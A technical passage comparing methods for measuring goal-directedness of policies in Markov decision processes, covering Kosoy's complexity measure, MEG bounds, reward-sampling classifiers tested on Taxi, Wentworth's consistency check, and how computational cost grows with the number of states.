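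They proved that their version can still learn to predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. They also proved that it is computable in doubly exponential time, but not in polynomial time. Doubly exponential means growth like 2^(2ⁿ) for a sequence of n bits. Ten moves among four actions take 20 bits, and 2^(2²⁰) has more than 300,000 digits. If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, the bound drops to exponential time. Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that limits on computation typically lead to agents that are computable but still intractable.

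In the agent-or-device score, the speed prior on devices penalises a device that plans for its planning time. This removes the limit on the odds in favour of an agent. However, the agent explanation has no penalty for planning, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent if every device can be rewritten as one. They suggest weighting goals by 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)), which counts each goal's description length twice.

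Orseau and colleagues do not test this correction, but we can apply it to the earlier gridworld examples, whose devices have no speed prior:

| Behaviour and goals | P(agent) with 2^(−ℓ) | P(agent) with 2^(−2ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 24 steps, 4²⁴ goals of 48 bits each | 0.9999 | 0.00000000003 |
| Ten moves along a corridor, four goals of 2 bits each | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The correction removes the goals that restate reaction tables and reduces the weight of a short goal by only a factor of four. But the factor of 2 in the exponent is a choice, and it works only if the weights are not rescaled to add up to 1. All the tables have the same length, so rescaling would restore their original weights.

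### Kosoy's automata

Kosoy has also proposed a version of her measure that includes the cost of computation. It represents a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. A program P writes out a circuit, and the circuit runs the automaton. The cost C is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of P
- the logarithm of the size of the circuit, which stands for the time the policy needs to act
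- the space the policy needs, which is the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of internal states, whichever is larger
- the logarithm of the time P takes to run
- the space P needs while it runs

The weights set how much each term counts relative to description length, which has weight 1. Kosoy takes logarithms of the times so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing n bits into the program. A policy has a score of at least g if, for some utility function U and some beliefs, every policy that does at least as well has complexity of at least C(U) + g, plus a penalty for how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior.

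Unlike K, this measure is computable when it counts P's running time. Suppose it is P's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. We can check whether a policy's value is c or less by running each program of ℓ ≤ c bits for 2^(c−ℓ) steps, which takes about c · 2^c steps in total. At a billion steps per second, c = 30 takes half a minute and c = 60 takes about 2,200 years. Computing the score requires comparing the policy with all policies that do as well, and Kosoy lists the complexity of that task as an open problem.

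The resulting scores would be low in a small MDP, because optimal policies are easy to find when we can list the states, and the measure gives low scores to such policies. An optimal policy's complexity is at most that of its utility function, plus a constant, plus the logarithm of the planning time. Planning in CliffWorld takes at most 12,800 multiplications, so the logarithm is less than 14 bits, and doubling the planning time adds only one bit.

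### Sampling short programs

We can also avoid computing K by drawing programs at random. If each bit of a program comes from a coin toss, a program of ℓ bits is drawn with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is its Solomonoff weight. The unweighted average over the sampled programs then estimates the weighted sum.

Legg and Veness approximated universal intelligence in 2011. Legg and Hutter had defined this measure as an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Veness generated random programs in a very small programming language, treated each program as an environment, limited its computation per step, and averaged the rewards that various learning algorithms earned. The results depend on the choice of language, which serves as the universal machine. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* criticises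 universal intelligence for this dependence, because no theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter an agent's score, whereas such a change alters the goal-directedness score g by at most a constant.

For a goal-directedness score, the programs would output reward functions. We would run the planner on each and average the probabilities that the resulting policies assign to the recorded moves. Statistical formulas give the sampling error, but only for the prior restricted to programs that finish within the time limit.

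The computing time depends on how rare the goals that fit are. A particular 30-bit goal turns up about once in a billion samples, and every valid sample needs its own planning pass. If each pass takes 12,800 multiplications, as in CliffWorld, and the computer does a billion per second, finding that goal takes about four hours. A 40-bit goal takes over five months.

### How rarely a random policy does as well

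Kosoy's g′ requires the probability that a random policy does at least as well as π. When actions are uniformly random, the obvious way to estimate this probability is to simulate many runs and count the successes, but this fails when the probability is tiny. On the 10-by-10 grid, 48,620 of the 4¹⁸ possible 18-move sequences lead from one corner to the opposite one, so a random run succeeds about once in 1.4 million tries. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 140 million runs. If a million runs contain no success, we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below three in a million. For a task that requires one exact sequence of 40 moves, we would need about 10²⁴ runs to expect a single success.

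If the rewards are whole numbers and moves always succeed, exact counting is better. For each pair of a square and a total reward so far, we store the number of action sequences that produce that combination, and update these counts after each step. CliffWorld without wind has 40 squares and at most 801 possible totals over 40 steps, so this takes about 5 million additions. With arbitrary fractional rewards, almost every sequence may have a different total, so the table can become too large.

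Soft value iteration gives a bound that works for any rewards. If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the soft value F(β) at the start of a run is the logarithm of a sum over all action sequences, in which each sequence contributes e^(β · return). Take β ≥ 0. Every sequence with a return of at least u contributes at least e^(βu), so there can be at most e^(F(β) − βu) such sequences. Dividing by the total number of sequences, |A|ᵀ, gives:

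Pr(return ≥ u) ≤ exp( −[ β · u − F(β) + T · log |A| ] )

This is a Chernoff bound. The expression in square brackets is the known-utility score at β, and its maximum is MEG, so the probability is at most exp(−MEG). One run of Algorithm 1 therefore bounds the probability of an event that may be far too rare to sample.

For a policy that always reaches the opposite corner, with a reward of 1 for being there at the end, MEG is 14.2 nats. The bound is exact here because exp(−14.2) equals the 1 in 1.4 million chance given earlier. The bound is looser for intermediate policies. A mouse that gets the cheese in 8 of 10 choices has a MEG of 1.93 nats, which gives a bound of 0.146, while the chance of 8 or more successes in 10 coin tosses is 0.055.

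The bound holds only when u is at least the average return of random play. If the mouse gets the cheese only twice in ten choices, MEG is again 1.93, but a random mouse does at least that well with probability 0.989. The best β is then negative, and exp(−MEG) instead bounds the probability that a random mouse does that badly or worse.

Transitions also have to be deterministic, because otherwise a random run can succeed by luck. Suppose action A yields the cheese with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.8. Always choosing A has a MEG of log 2, so the bound would be 0.5, but a random mouse gets the cheese 85% of the time. The bound holds again if we compare the average returns of whole policies instead of single runs, and draw each random policy by choosing an action independently for every state and time step. (The proof uses Hölder's inequality in place of the count.)

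Dividing MEG by log 2 converts it to bits, and subtracting the length of any description of U gives a lower bound on a version of g′ with uniformly random action sequences. Finding a shorter description can only raise the bound, so this version avoids the problem with differences. For policies that are optimal for the three goals in the staircase example, the bounds are:

| Goal | MEG in bits | Description in bits | Difference |
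|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 20.4 | 6.6 | 13.8 |
| Follow the route, with the route code | 36 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| Follow the route, with the full table | 36 | 500 | −464 |

MEG alone ranks the two route-following goals first, but adding the penalty puts the corner goal ahead of them. These figures do not carry over to Kosoy's own g′, because her Solomonoff prior favours simple policies, including short programs that plan a route to the corner. A policy drawn from that prior is therefore far more likely to do well than one that moves at random.

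## Sampling reward functions and training a classifier

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for far more reward functions than others. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) based a score on this difference in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They draw a reward function at random and find an optimal policy for it. They compare the probability that this procedure produces the policy under test with the probability of getting the same policy by picking a random action in every state. They call the score coherence, while Xu and Rivera, who extended the work, call it goal-directedness.

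The definition covers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, in MDPs where each action has one certain outcome. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| such policies. The score uses two ways of drawing one of them:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) gives every policy the same probability.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward between −1 and 1 for each transition, independently and with equal weight on all values, and takes a policy that is optimal for these rewards.

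The score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = P(π | URS) · |A|^|S|

A score of 1 means π is equally likely under both methods. The average score over all policies is always 1.

### Four policies on two squares

Suppose there are two squares, A and B, and on each the agent can stay or move to the other. This gives four policies, so each has a probability of 0.25 under UPS. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can work out the URS probabilities exactly:

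| Policy | URS probability, rewards on transitions | Score | URS probability, rewards on squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 0.340 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Go to B and stay | 0.340 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always move | 0.292 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0.029 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Always staying is rarely optimal because it is optimal only if the rewards for staying on A and on B are almost equal. Otherwise, moving to the better square earns more reward. Always moving can be optimal if the moves themselves earn rewards, but not if rewards depend only on the square, because one square is then better than the other.

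The discount factor also affects the score. If it is 0, only the next reward counts, and each action in a state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so every policy scores exactly 1.

### Sparse and terminal-state rewards

URS gives a reward to every transition, whereas uniform sparsity sampling (USS) uses sparsity as a simplicity prior. USS draws a number k, gives random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions, and sets all other rewards to zero. In the small MDPs, k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to the number of transitions, so on average about half of the transitions have a reward. A third method, which Xu used in a later experiment, gives rewards only to terminal states, where an episode ends.

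We can take the ratio of the probabilities from any two of these methods. The USS probability divided by the URS probability measures how sparse the rewards behind a policy are, given that the policy is optimal for some random rewards.

Xu, Ngo and Soto note that with k = 1 many policies would score 0, since few policies are optimal for a single rewarded transition, but this is true only if the reward is positive. If it is negative, every policy that avoids the transition is optimal. With four actions per state, a policy avoids three quarters of all transitions, and if the sampler breaks ties at random, every policy scores at least 0.5. Tie-breaking therefore affects the score, and a solver that always takes the first of several equally good actions would also give a classifier an unintended clue.

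Real agents are rarely exactly optimal, and a policy with a mistake in one state may be optimal for very different rewards. Both papers therefore suggest first sampling a performance level and then a policy that reaches it, for example by stopping training early.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that neither behavioural scores nor classifiers can distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain time. The URS score does not require choosing between them, because it counts every reward function for which the policy is optimal. Sparsity, however, depends on the level of detail, since recording one more variable could split a rewarded square into ten states and turn one nonzero reward into ten.

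### From a classifier's probability to a score

The obvious way to estimate P(π | URS) is to draw many reward functions, solve the MDP for each, and count how often the solution is π. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, so a policy with a score of 1 appears about once in a million draws, and estimating its score to within 10% takes about 100 million draws. If solving the MDP takes 4,000 updates, a computer that does a billion updates per second needs about seven minutes. The same computer would need nearly 30 years for an MDP with 20 states.

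Xu and Rivera add that tiny changes in the rewards can change the optimal policy. If two routes to a valuable state are equally good, slightly increasing a reward on one of them means that policies that take the other are no longer optimal.

They therefore estimate the score indirectly. Suppose we toss a fair coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and show the policy to someone who did not see the coin. Write x for P(π | URS) and y for P(π | UPS). With even odds, Bayes' rule works as it does for agents and devices, so the probability that the coin landed heads is:

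p = x / (x + y)

Multiplying out gives p · y = (1 − p) · x, so:

G(π) = x / y = p / (1 − p)

For the policy "go to A and stay", with rewards on transitions, p is 0.340/(0.340 + 0.25), or 0.576, so p/(1 − p) is 0.576/0.424, or 1.36, as in the table. To estimate p, we generate many policies by each method, label them, and train a binary classifier to predict the label without using the rewards as input.

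The formula is exact only for a perfect classifier that takes the whole policy and the whole MDP as input. A classifier that is given only the number of states where the policy stays put can at best learn how much more common that number is under URS than under UPS. With ten states, that number has eleven possible values, so the classifier can assign at most eleven different scores to a million policies.

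Errors also grow quickly near the top of the scale. If p is 0.99, the score is 99, and if p is 0.999, it is 999. Xu and Rivera suggest splitting a large ratio into smaller ones:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

One classifier then estimates each factor. The paper also proposes intermediate methods, such as drawing a random value for every state and then drawing a reward function that fits those values.

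### Ten thousand random MDPs

The first experiment used deterministic MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. The researchers generated 10,000 such MDPs, solved half of them for sparse random rewards, and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network with 64 units per layer to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

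They tried three sets of features:

- the policy itself, with the discount factor and the full table of transitions
- the number of steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each starting state, and the length of that loop
- the number of states directly reachable from the states the policy visits (its out-arrows), and whether it stays put in a self-loop

Self-loops predicted the label best, followed by out-arrows and then the distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do noticeably better than the logistic regression. Xu and Rivera plot the accuracies, with error bars from 30 separately trained classifiers, but do not give the values in the text.

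Policies with more out-arrows and fewer self-loops were more likely to come from sampled rewards. Staying put everywhere is seldom optimal because, as in the two-square example, somewhere else is usually better. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which show that in many MDPs optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep their options open. They take the match as evidence that the score captures power-seeking and other properties of goal-directed agents. But the classifier learned to separate optimal policies from random ones, so it was bound to find features of optimal policies, and the match therefore supports the theorems more than the score.

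Classifiers could not reliably separate USS from URS in these MDPs. Xu, Ngo and Soto report that the two methods gave nearly equal results. This is plausible because half of all transitions have a reward even under the "sparse" method.

MDPs with less structure were also harder to classify. When each action led to all states with random probabilities, the researchers drew 10,000 reward functions and found that the most frequent optimal policy occurred only one to three times. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly, which makes sense because such actions all lead to similar mixtures of states, so the best choice depends mostly on the immediate reward. But the count is weak evidence for this. If these MDPs also had a million policies, one with a score of 100 would turn up about once in 10,000 draws, so the count could not distinguish it from a policy with a score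 of 1.

### Taxi

Taxi is a standard test environment from OpenAI's Gym library, in which a taxi on a small grid has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. It has 500 states and 6 actions, so there are about 10³⁸⁹ policies. Xu first applied the method to it in April 2024, in these steps:

1. Draw 50 reward functions with rewards only on terminal states, and 50 with a random reward everywhere.
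2. Train an agent on each for 1,000 episodes by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state and corrects it after every move.
3. Turn each table into a policy by taking the action with the highest value.
4. Train classifiers to tell which kind of reward produced each policy.

The classifiers were a two-layer fully connected network and a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring states. Their input was only the policies, because the tables trained on terminal rewards contained much smaller numbers, which would have identified them. With the right settings and enough attempts, both classifiers reached a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing, but the graph network did so more reliably.

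A low loss shows that the two kinds of policy differ, but not that the difference involves goals. Xu therefore tested the graph networks on other policies: agents trained for 20,000 episodes on Taxi's normal rewards, agents that also used Monte Carlo tree search (planning by simulating many possible futures), and trained agents with 70 to 80 actions changed so that they got stuck in loops. As Xu expected, the networks rated the damaged agents as less coherent.

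Xu and Rivera repeated the experiment with 10,000 training episodes per agent and sparse rewards on 1% of the states instead of terminal rewards, but this time they call the results inconclusive. The classifiers rated the normal Taxi agents as trained on dense rewards, although Taxi's main reward comes only when the passenger arrives. They suggest this is because a taxi can earn that reward only once, while an agent with random rewards on states can circle back to collect the same reward repeatedly. When they put rewards on 10% of the states, the ratings of all the test policies moved towards "sparse".

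The damaged agents now scored about the same as the undamaged ones. The researchers also swapped the actions in pairs, which in Taxi exchanges north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The resulting taxi drives in the opposite direction everywhere, but its rating did not change. The researchers concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays in the same state.

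Xu and Rivera kept only classifiers with a test loss below 0.6, so the test policies are no longer an independent check on those classifiers.

### Training length and continuous states

In the April experiment, the classifier at first rated normal Taxi agents as likely to have sparse rewards, as expected, but their ratings declined once they had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes. The agents used to train the classifier had trained for only 1,000 episodes. Xu inferred that scoring an agent may take about as much computation as training it, since the agents used to train the classifier need similar training. With 50 agents of each kind, the computation could be closer to a hundred training runs, although the same classifier can then score other agents in that environment.

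The later classifiers gave normal Taxi agents ratings near zero after almost any amount of training. Xu and Rivera think this suggests that briefly trained comparison agents may be enough. A classifier that gives nearly the same rating to everything would also produce this result. Their reinforcement learning experiments took about three hours in total on a laptop.

Training was unnecessary for Taxi, because value iteration could have computed the optimal policies. Xu and Rivera describe the environment as too complex for this method, but one round takes only 500 × 6 = 3,000 updates, one for each state-action pair. With their discount factor of 0.99, about 1,400 rounds reduce the error by a factor of a million. That is about 4 million updates per reward function, which take well under a second in a fast language. Exactly optimal policies would also have removed any effect of training length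 on the comparison set.

In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the states are continuous, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same one. Drawing a separate reward for each state it meets then amounts to adding noise, and the sparse and dense methods become indistinguishable. Xu suggested dividing the states into a finite number of cells but did not try it.

### The score as a volume

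In small MDPs, we can compute the score without a classifier. With 10 states, a program can keep a counter for each of the 4¹⁰ policies, so the 100 million draws needed to score one policy can score every policy in that MDP. Comparing these scores with the classifiers' scores would show directly how accurate the classifiers are, but the papers do not report such a comparison.

For a single policy there is a more direct method, based on a result that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. The reward functions for which a given policy is optimal are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Let V(s) be the discounted return of π from state s. Then π is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a, with s′ as the state that a leads to:

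R(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ≤ V(s)

V is a weighted sum of the rewards that π collects, so both sides of each inequality are linear in the rewards. For 10 states and 4 actions, there are 30 inequalities and 40 unknown rewards, and each reward is between −1 and 1. The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, inside a 40-dimensional cube. P(π | URS) is the fraction of the cube's volume that the polytope fills.

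In the two-square example, the cube has four dimensions. Always moving is optimal if staying on A earns at most (m + 0.9n)/1.9 and staying on B earns at most (n + 0.9m)/1.9, where m is the reward for moving from A to B and n is the reward for moving back. Both inequalities hold in 29.2% of the cube.

The exact volume of a polytope becomes hard to compute as the number of dimensions grows. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing it from the polytope's inequalities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm computes the volume exactly in polynomial time.

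Random walks give good approximations. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan found the first polynomial-time method soon afterwards. For a policy's polytope, the idea works like this:

1. Start with the whole cube, whose volume is known.
2. Add the inequalities for one state, and estimate what fraction of the current solid satisfies them by sampling points from it.
3. Replace the solid with the part that satisfies them, and repeat for the next state.
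4. Multiply the fractions.

For a policy with a score of 1, the ten fractions have a geometric mean of about a quarter, so sampling can estimate each one easily unless one is unusually small. A walk called hit-and-run can sample from a solid. At each step, it picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line through the current point in that direction leaves the solid, and jumps to a random point between them. After enough jumps, the point is almost uniformly distributed.

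The first method needed on the order of n²³ steps in n dimensions. László Lovász and Santosh Vempala later reduced this to about n⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 40 dimensions, n⁴ is about 2.6 million, although the constant factors can be large.

The polytopes for URS allow a simpler method, because the 10 rewards that π collects determine V, and each of the other 30 rewards then only has to be below its own limit, V(s) − γ · V(s′). We can therefore draw just the 10 rewards, calculate the probability that each of the others is below its limit, multiply these 30 probabilities, and average the product over many draws. With a discount factor of 0, where we can calculate the sampling error exactly, 10% accuracy takes about 390,000 draws instead of 100 million. Drawing high rewards more often and correcting for it would reduce the number further.

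### Wentworth's consistency check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a test for policies that pursue a distant goal that takes much less computation. If there is no immediate reward, an agent should move to whichever next state is most valuable. No assignment of values fits an agent that moves from A to B and also from B to A when it could have stayed in either state, because each state would have to be more valuable than the other. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth uses a similar setting, a deterministic MDP where only the state at a final time has value.

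To check a policy, draw an arrow from each chosen next state to each one the policy rejected, and look for a cycle of arrows. A standard graph search does this in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Taxi has at most 500 × 5 = 2,500 arrows. We have to treat each choice as a strict preference, because an agent that values all states equally could do anything without contradiction. (Wentworth's full condition also links the value of each state to that of the next, which this check leaves out.)

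For rewards on states, a policy has a URS score of 0 exactly when it fails the check, provided that different actions in a state lead to different next states. If there is no cycle, we can choose values V that are consistent with all the arrows and set the reward of each state to V(s) − γ · V(s′), where s′ is the next state under the policy. The policy is then the only optimal one, even if the rewards change slightly, so its score is positive. If there is a cycle, only reward functions with exact ties can make the policy optimal, and the chance of drawing one is zero. On the two squares, "always move" and "always stay" fail the check, and both score 0 in the table.

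Passing means little in some environments. If an agent can never return to a state and only one path connects any two states, no two choices involve the same next states, so every policy passes. The check is also pass/fail, so a policy with one contradictory pair of moves among 500 states fails. A graded version could measure how often the policy takes the shortest path to the end state it chooses, and test whether its choices rank the end states consistently.

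Xu and Rivera question the definition itself because of a measurement on Taxi. They tracked the gap between each Q-table entry and the discounted value of the best next action. The gap should be close to zero if immediate payoffs don't matter, but they found that it grew during training. However, Q-learning moves this gap towards the immediate reward, which in Taxi is −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and +20 for a delivery. If the table starts with zeros, the gap has to grow as the agent learns, whether or not its choices are consistent.

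## How the cost grows with the number of states

All five computations use a planner, which in its basic form processes every state. They differ in how often they call the planner and what they do with its results.

### Counting updates

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of time steps, and K the largest number of states that one action can lead to. Value iteration, ordinary or soft, performs one update for every possible transition at each time step, so one plan takes S · A · K · T updates. CliffWorld, the windy grid of 40 squares, needs 40 × 4 × 2 = 320 updates per time step, or 12,800 for a run of 40 steps.

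| Computation | What the planner finds | Number of plans | Searched or averaged | Numbers stored | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-utility MEG | Soft-optimal policy for one utility function | About 20 values of β, two passes each | Search over β | 4S | Exact in the limit, a lower bound if stopped early | Environment, and the system's policy or runs |
| Unknown-utility MEG | Soft-optimal policy for the current utility function | Up to thousands of fitting steps, two passes each | Search over utilities and β | S · T | Exact in the limit for linear utilities, a lower bound for neural networks | Environment, and the system's policy or runs |
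| Agent or device | Best actions for one goal | One per goal | Average over goals, error rates and reactions | S | Exact for the listed goals and reactions | Environment and one run |
| Sampled goal programs | Best actions for one sampled goal | About 2^ℓ to find an ℓ-bit goal | Average over programs | S | Estimate for a time-limited prior | Environment and one run |
| Classifier on sampled rewards | Optimal policy for one random reward function | One per solved reward function (5,000 in the first experiment) | Fit of the classifier | S per training policy | Estimate without an error bound | Environment, and the system's action in every state |

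For each β, known-utility MEG requires the soft value at the start of the run and the return of the soft-optimal policy. One sweep backwards through time can compute both, with about as much computation as planning twice. The program then needs to store only four numbers per state, which are the two quantities at the current time step and at the one it has just finished.

Unknown-utility MEG also needs the visitation counts to determine which rewards to raise. Computing them takes a forward pass that uses the soft values from every time step, so the program must either store all S · T soft values, one for each state and time step, or recompute some of them.

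The agent-or-device score can be computed one goal at a time, reusing the same memory. Its averages over error rates and reactions have closed forms, and the computation they require depends on the length of the run, not the number of states. The same holds for sampled goal programs, though most samples are wasted on goals that don't fit. A classifier that takes whole policies as input needs an action for every state, both for each training policy and for the system under test.

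"Environment" means the transition probabilities, or at least the ability to try out policies. MacDermott and colleagues stress that MEG cannot be computed from observational data alone. "Exact" means up to rounding, because writing out the values in full may take exponentially many digits when the horizon is very long, as Balaji and colleagues point out.

### Adding crates to a grid

Suppose an agent on an open 10-by-10 grid can push three crates around. Each state records four positions, so there are 100⁴ = 10⁸ states, or about 94 million if no two objects can share a square. Moves always succeed, so K is 1 and each time step takes 4 × 10⁸ updates. One plan over 100 steps takes 4 × 10¹⁰ updates, and a thousand fitting steps take 4 × 10¹³, or 8 × 10¹³ with the forward passes.

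The times in this table are for backward passes on a computer that does a billion updates per second:

| Crates | States | One plan | 1,000 fitting steps | Memory for one value per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.00004 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 800 bytes |
| 1 | 10⁴ | 0.004 seconds | 4 seconds | 80 kB |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes | 8 MB |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 40 seconds | 11 hours | 800 MB |
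| 4 | 10¹⁰ | 67 minutes | 46 days | 80 GB |
| 5 | 10¹² | 4.6 days | 13 years | 8 TB |

With three crates, memory is a tighter limit than time, because storing the soft values for all 100 time steps takes 80 GB. A program needs only 16 GB if it stores every tenth step and recalculates the others in blocks of ten. This adds roughly one more backward pass.

Treating the crates as interchangeable reduces the number of states to about 16 million, but we can't do this if one of the candidate goals is "put crate 2 in the corner". When planning for a single goal, we can ignore any detail that doesn't affect it, but a simplification used to compute a goal-directedness score has to be valid for every candidate goal.

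### Sparse and dense transition tables

The crate figures assume that the program skips impossible transitions. A dense table instead stores a probability for every action and every pair of states, including the zeros. For CliffWorld, this means 6,400 entries instead of 320, which makes no practical difference. For three crates, it means 4 × 10¹⁶ entries instead of 4 × 10⁸, and reading the table once would take 15 months.

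Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to log(H)*, measures the running time of dynamic programming as the number of nonzero transition probabilities times the horizon. With S states and A actions in each, the number of nonzero transition probabilities ranges from S · A, when every action has one certain outcome, to S² · A, when every action can lead to any state.

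Every algorithm must read most of a dense table. Chen and Wang (2017), in *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, prove that even a randomized algorithm needs time at least proportional to S² · A to find a nearly optimal policy with probability 0.9. This holds even when the allowed error is about a quarter of the highest possible value. In their proof, every action in a group of states leads to a bad or mediocre state, except for one action in one state that may lead to a good one. An algorithm that skips much of the table will probably miss this exception.

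The lower bound depends on the format of the table. If the table lists cumulative probabilities, or stores the probabilities in binary trees, a program can draw a random next state without first scanning a whole row. The lower bound then drops to the order of S · A/ε, where ε is the allowed error as a share of the highest possible value. Chen and Wang conjecture that an MDP is easier to solve when a program can simulate it quickly.

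These theorems are about finding a policy, but similar reasoning applies to computing a score. Suppose a mouse faces 1,000 doors and opens one that has cheese behind it. If no other door has cheese, the mouse's known-utility MEG is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. If one other door has cheese, the score is log 500 ≈ 6.2 nats. A program that has checked only half of the other doors without finding cheese can't determine which score is correct.

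### From a list of states to a description

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving an MDP is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. It most likely has no algorithm that becomes dramatically faster on many processors. Within one time step, however, different processors can update different states, since each update uses only the values from the previous round. Extra processors therefore help when there are many states, but not when there are many time steps. The paper also gives very fast parallel algorithms for deterministic MDPs, such as the crate grid.

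They also showed that planning becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent can't see the full state, so a polynomial-time algorithm is even less likely than for NP-complete problems. MacDermott and colleagues give an example of such an agent, a mouse that smells which way the cheese is but doesn't know its own position. Their definition of MEG covers this example, but their algorithms are only for MDPs.

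The polynomial bound holds only when the input is a full list of states, which for the crate grid is far longer than its rules. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, covers environments described by true-or-false variables and rules for how each action changes them. Deciding from such a description whether some plan reaches the goal with a given probability is EXP-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time in some cases. If the plan can have only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

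Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete, which makes it about as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. MEG needs the expected return of the system's own policy, so computing a goal-directedness score can be hard before any planning starts. But the same description lets us simulate a step quickly, so we can estimate the return from sample runs. For runs of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,000 runs give the return to within 1 with 95% confidence, however many states there are.

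*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies problems by complexity for many combinations of process description and policy type. The results range from problems that suit parallel computers to ones that need exponential space.

A score that calls a planner polynomially many times takes polynomial time in the number of states when they are listed explicitly, but it can take exponential time in the length of a compact description of the process. Using a soft planner, as MEG does, doesn't avoid this exponential time. The soft value divided by β exceeds the best possible return by at most T · log A/β, where T is the number of steps and A is the number of actions. For 100 steps and four actions, β = 14,000 brings the difference below 0.01, so a fast way to compute soft values for every β would also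 solve ordinary planning problems fast.

### Avoiding part of the planning

The theorems describe the worst case, and a particular score may not need a plan that covers every state. Littman and colleagues note that in practice we often know the starting state, and that real-time dynamic programming can then find an optimal policy without necessarily considering every state. In the crate grid, an agent can reach at most 87,381 states within eight moves, which is fewer than one in a thousand of its states.

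This helps the agent-or-device score, which requires the best actions only in the states the system visited, more than it helps MEG. A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so every reachable state contributes to the soft value. Leaving some out makes the soft value too low and the MEG score too high.

If moves always succeed, the agent-or-device score has a much better shortcut. The best action for reaching a state is the one whose next state is closest to it. We can therefore search outwards from the run instead of planning backwards from each goal:

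1. For a state in the run, take the (at most four) states that one move can lead to.
2. From each of them, run a breadth-first search, which finds the number of moves to every other state.
3. For every goal, check whether the system's move led to one of the closest next states, and update that goal's likelihood.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the next state in the run.

With three crates and a run of 100 moves, the shortcut requires at most 400 searches of 4 × 10⁸ operations each. The searches take under three minutes in total, and the comparisons take about 40 seconds. This covers every arrangement of the agent and the crates as a possible goal, whereas planning separately for all 10⁸ goals would take 127 years. The shortcut fails if moves have random outcomes, because the distance to a goal then no longer determines the best action.

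A planner can also save time by updating a state only if the value of one of its possible next states has just changed noticeably. *Fast Value Iteration for Goal-Directed Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Zhang, 1997) uses this rule in versions of value iteration for problems with a single goal state, where values far from the goal stay at zero in the early rounds. In simulated office corridors, the best version was three times as fast as ordinary value iteration on the smallest problem and six times as fast on the largest. Adding a single crate to a grid would increase the running time by a much larger factor.

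Finally, a search over utility functions can work with values instead of rewards. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, avoid solving a planning problem for each candidate reward by constructing their functions so that the optimality equation always holds. The idea is easiest to see for a soft-optimal agent with a discount factor γ, no fixed horizon, and rewards on states:

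w(s) = β · R(s) + log Σ over actions a of exp[ γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′) ]

We usually choose the rewards R and solve for the values w, but we can also choose any w and compute R from it, because w fixes every other term in the equation. The action probabilities depend only on the values of the next states, so we can fit w directly to the recorded moves. Any local maximum of this fitting problem is also a global maximum, and a run of 100 moves in the crate grid requires fitting at most 400 values instead of 10⁸.

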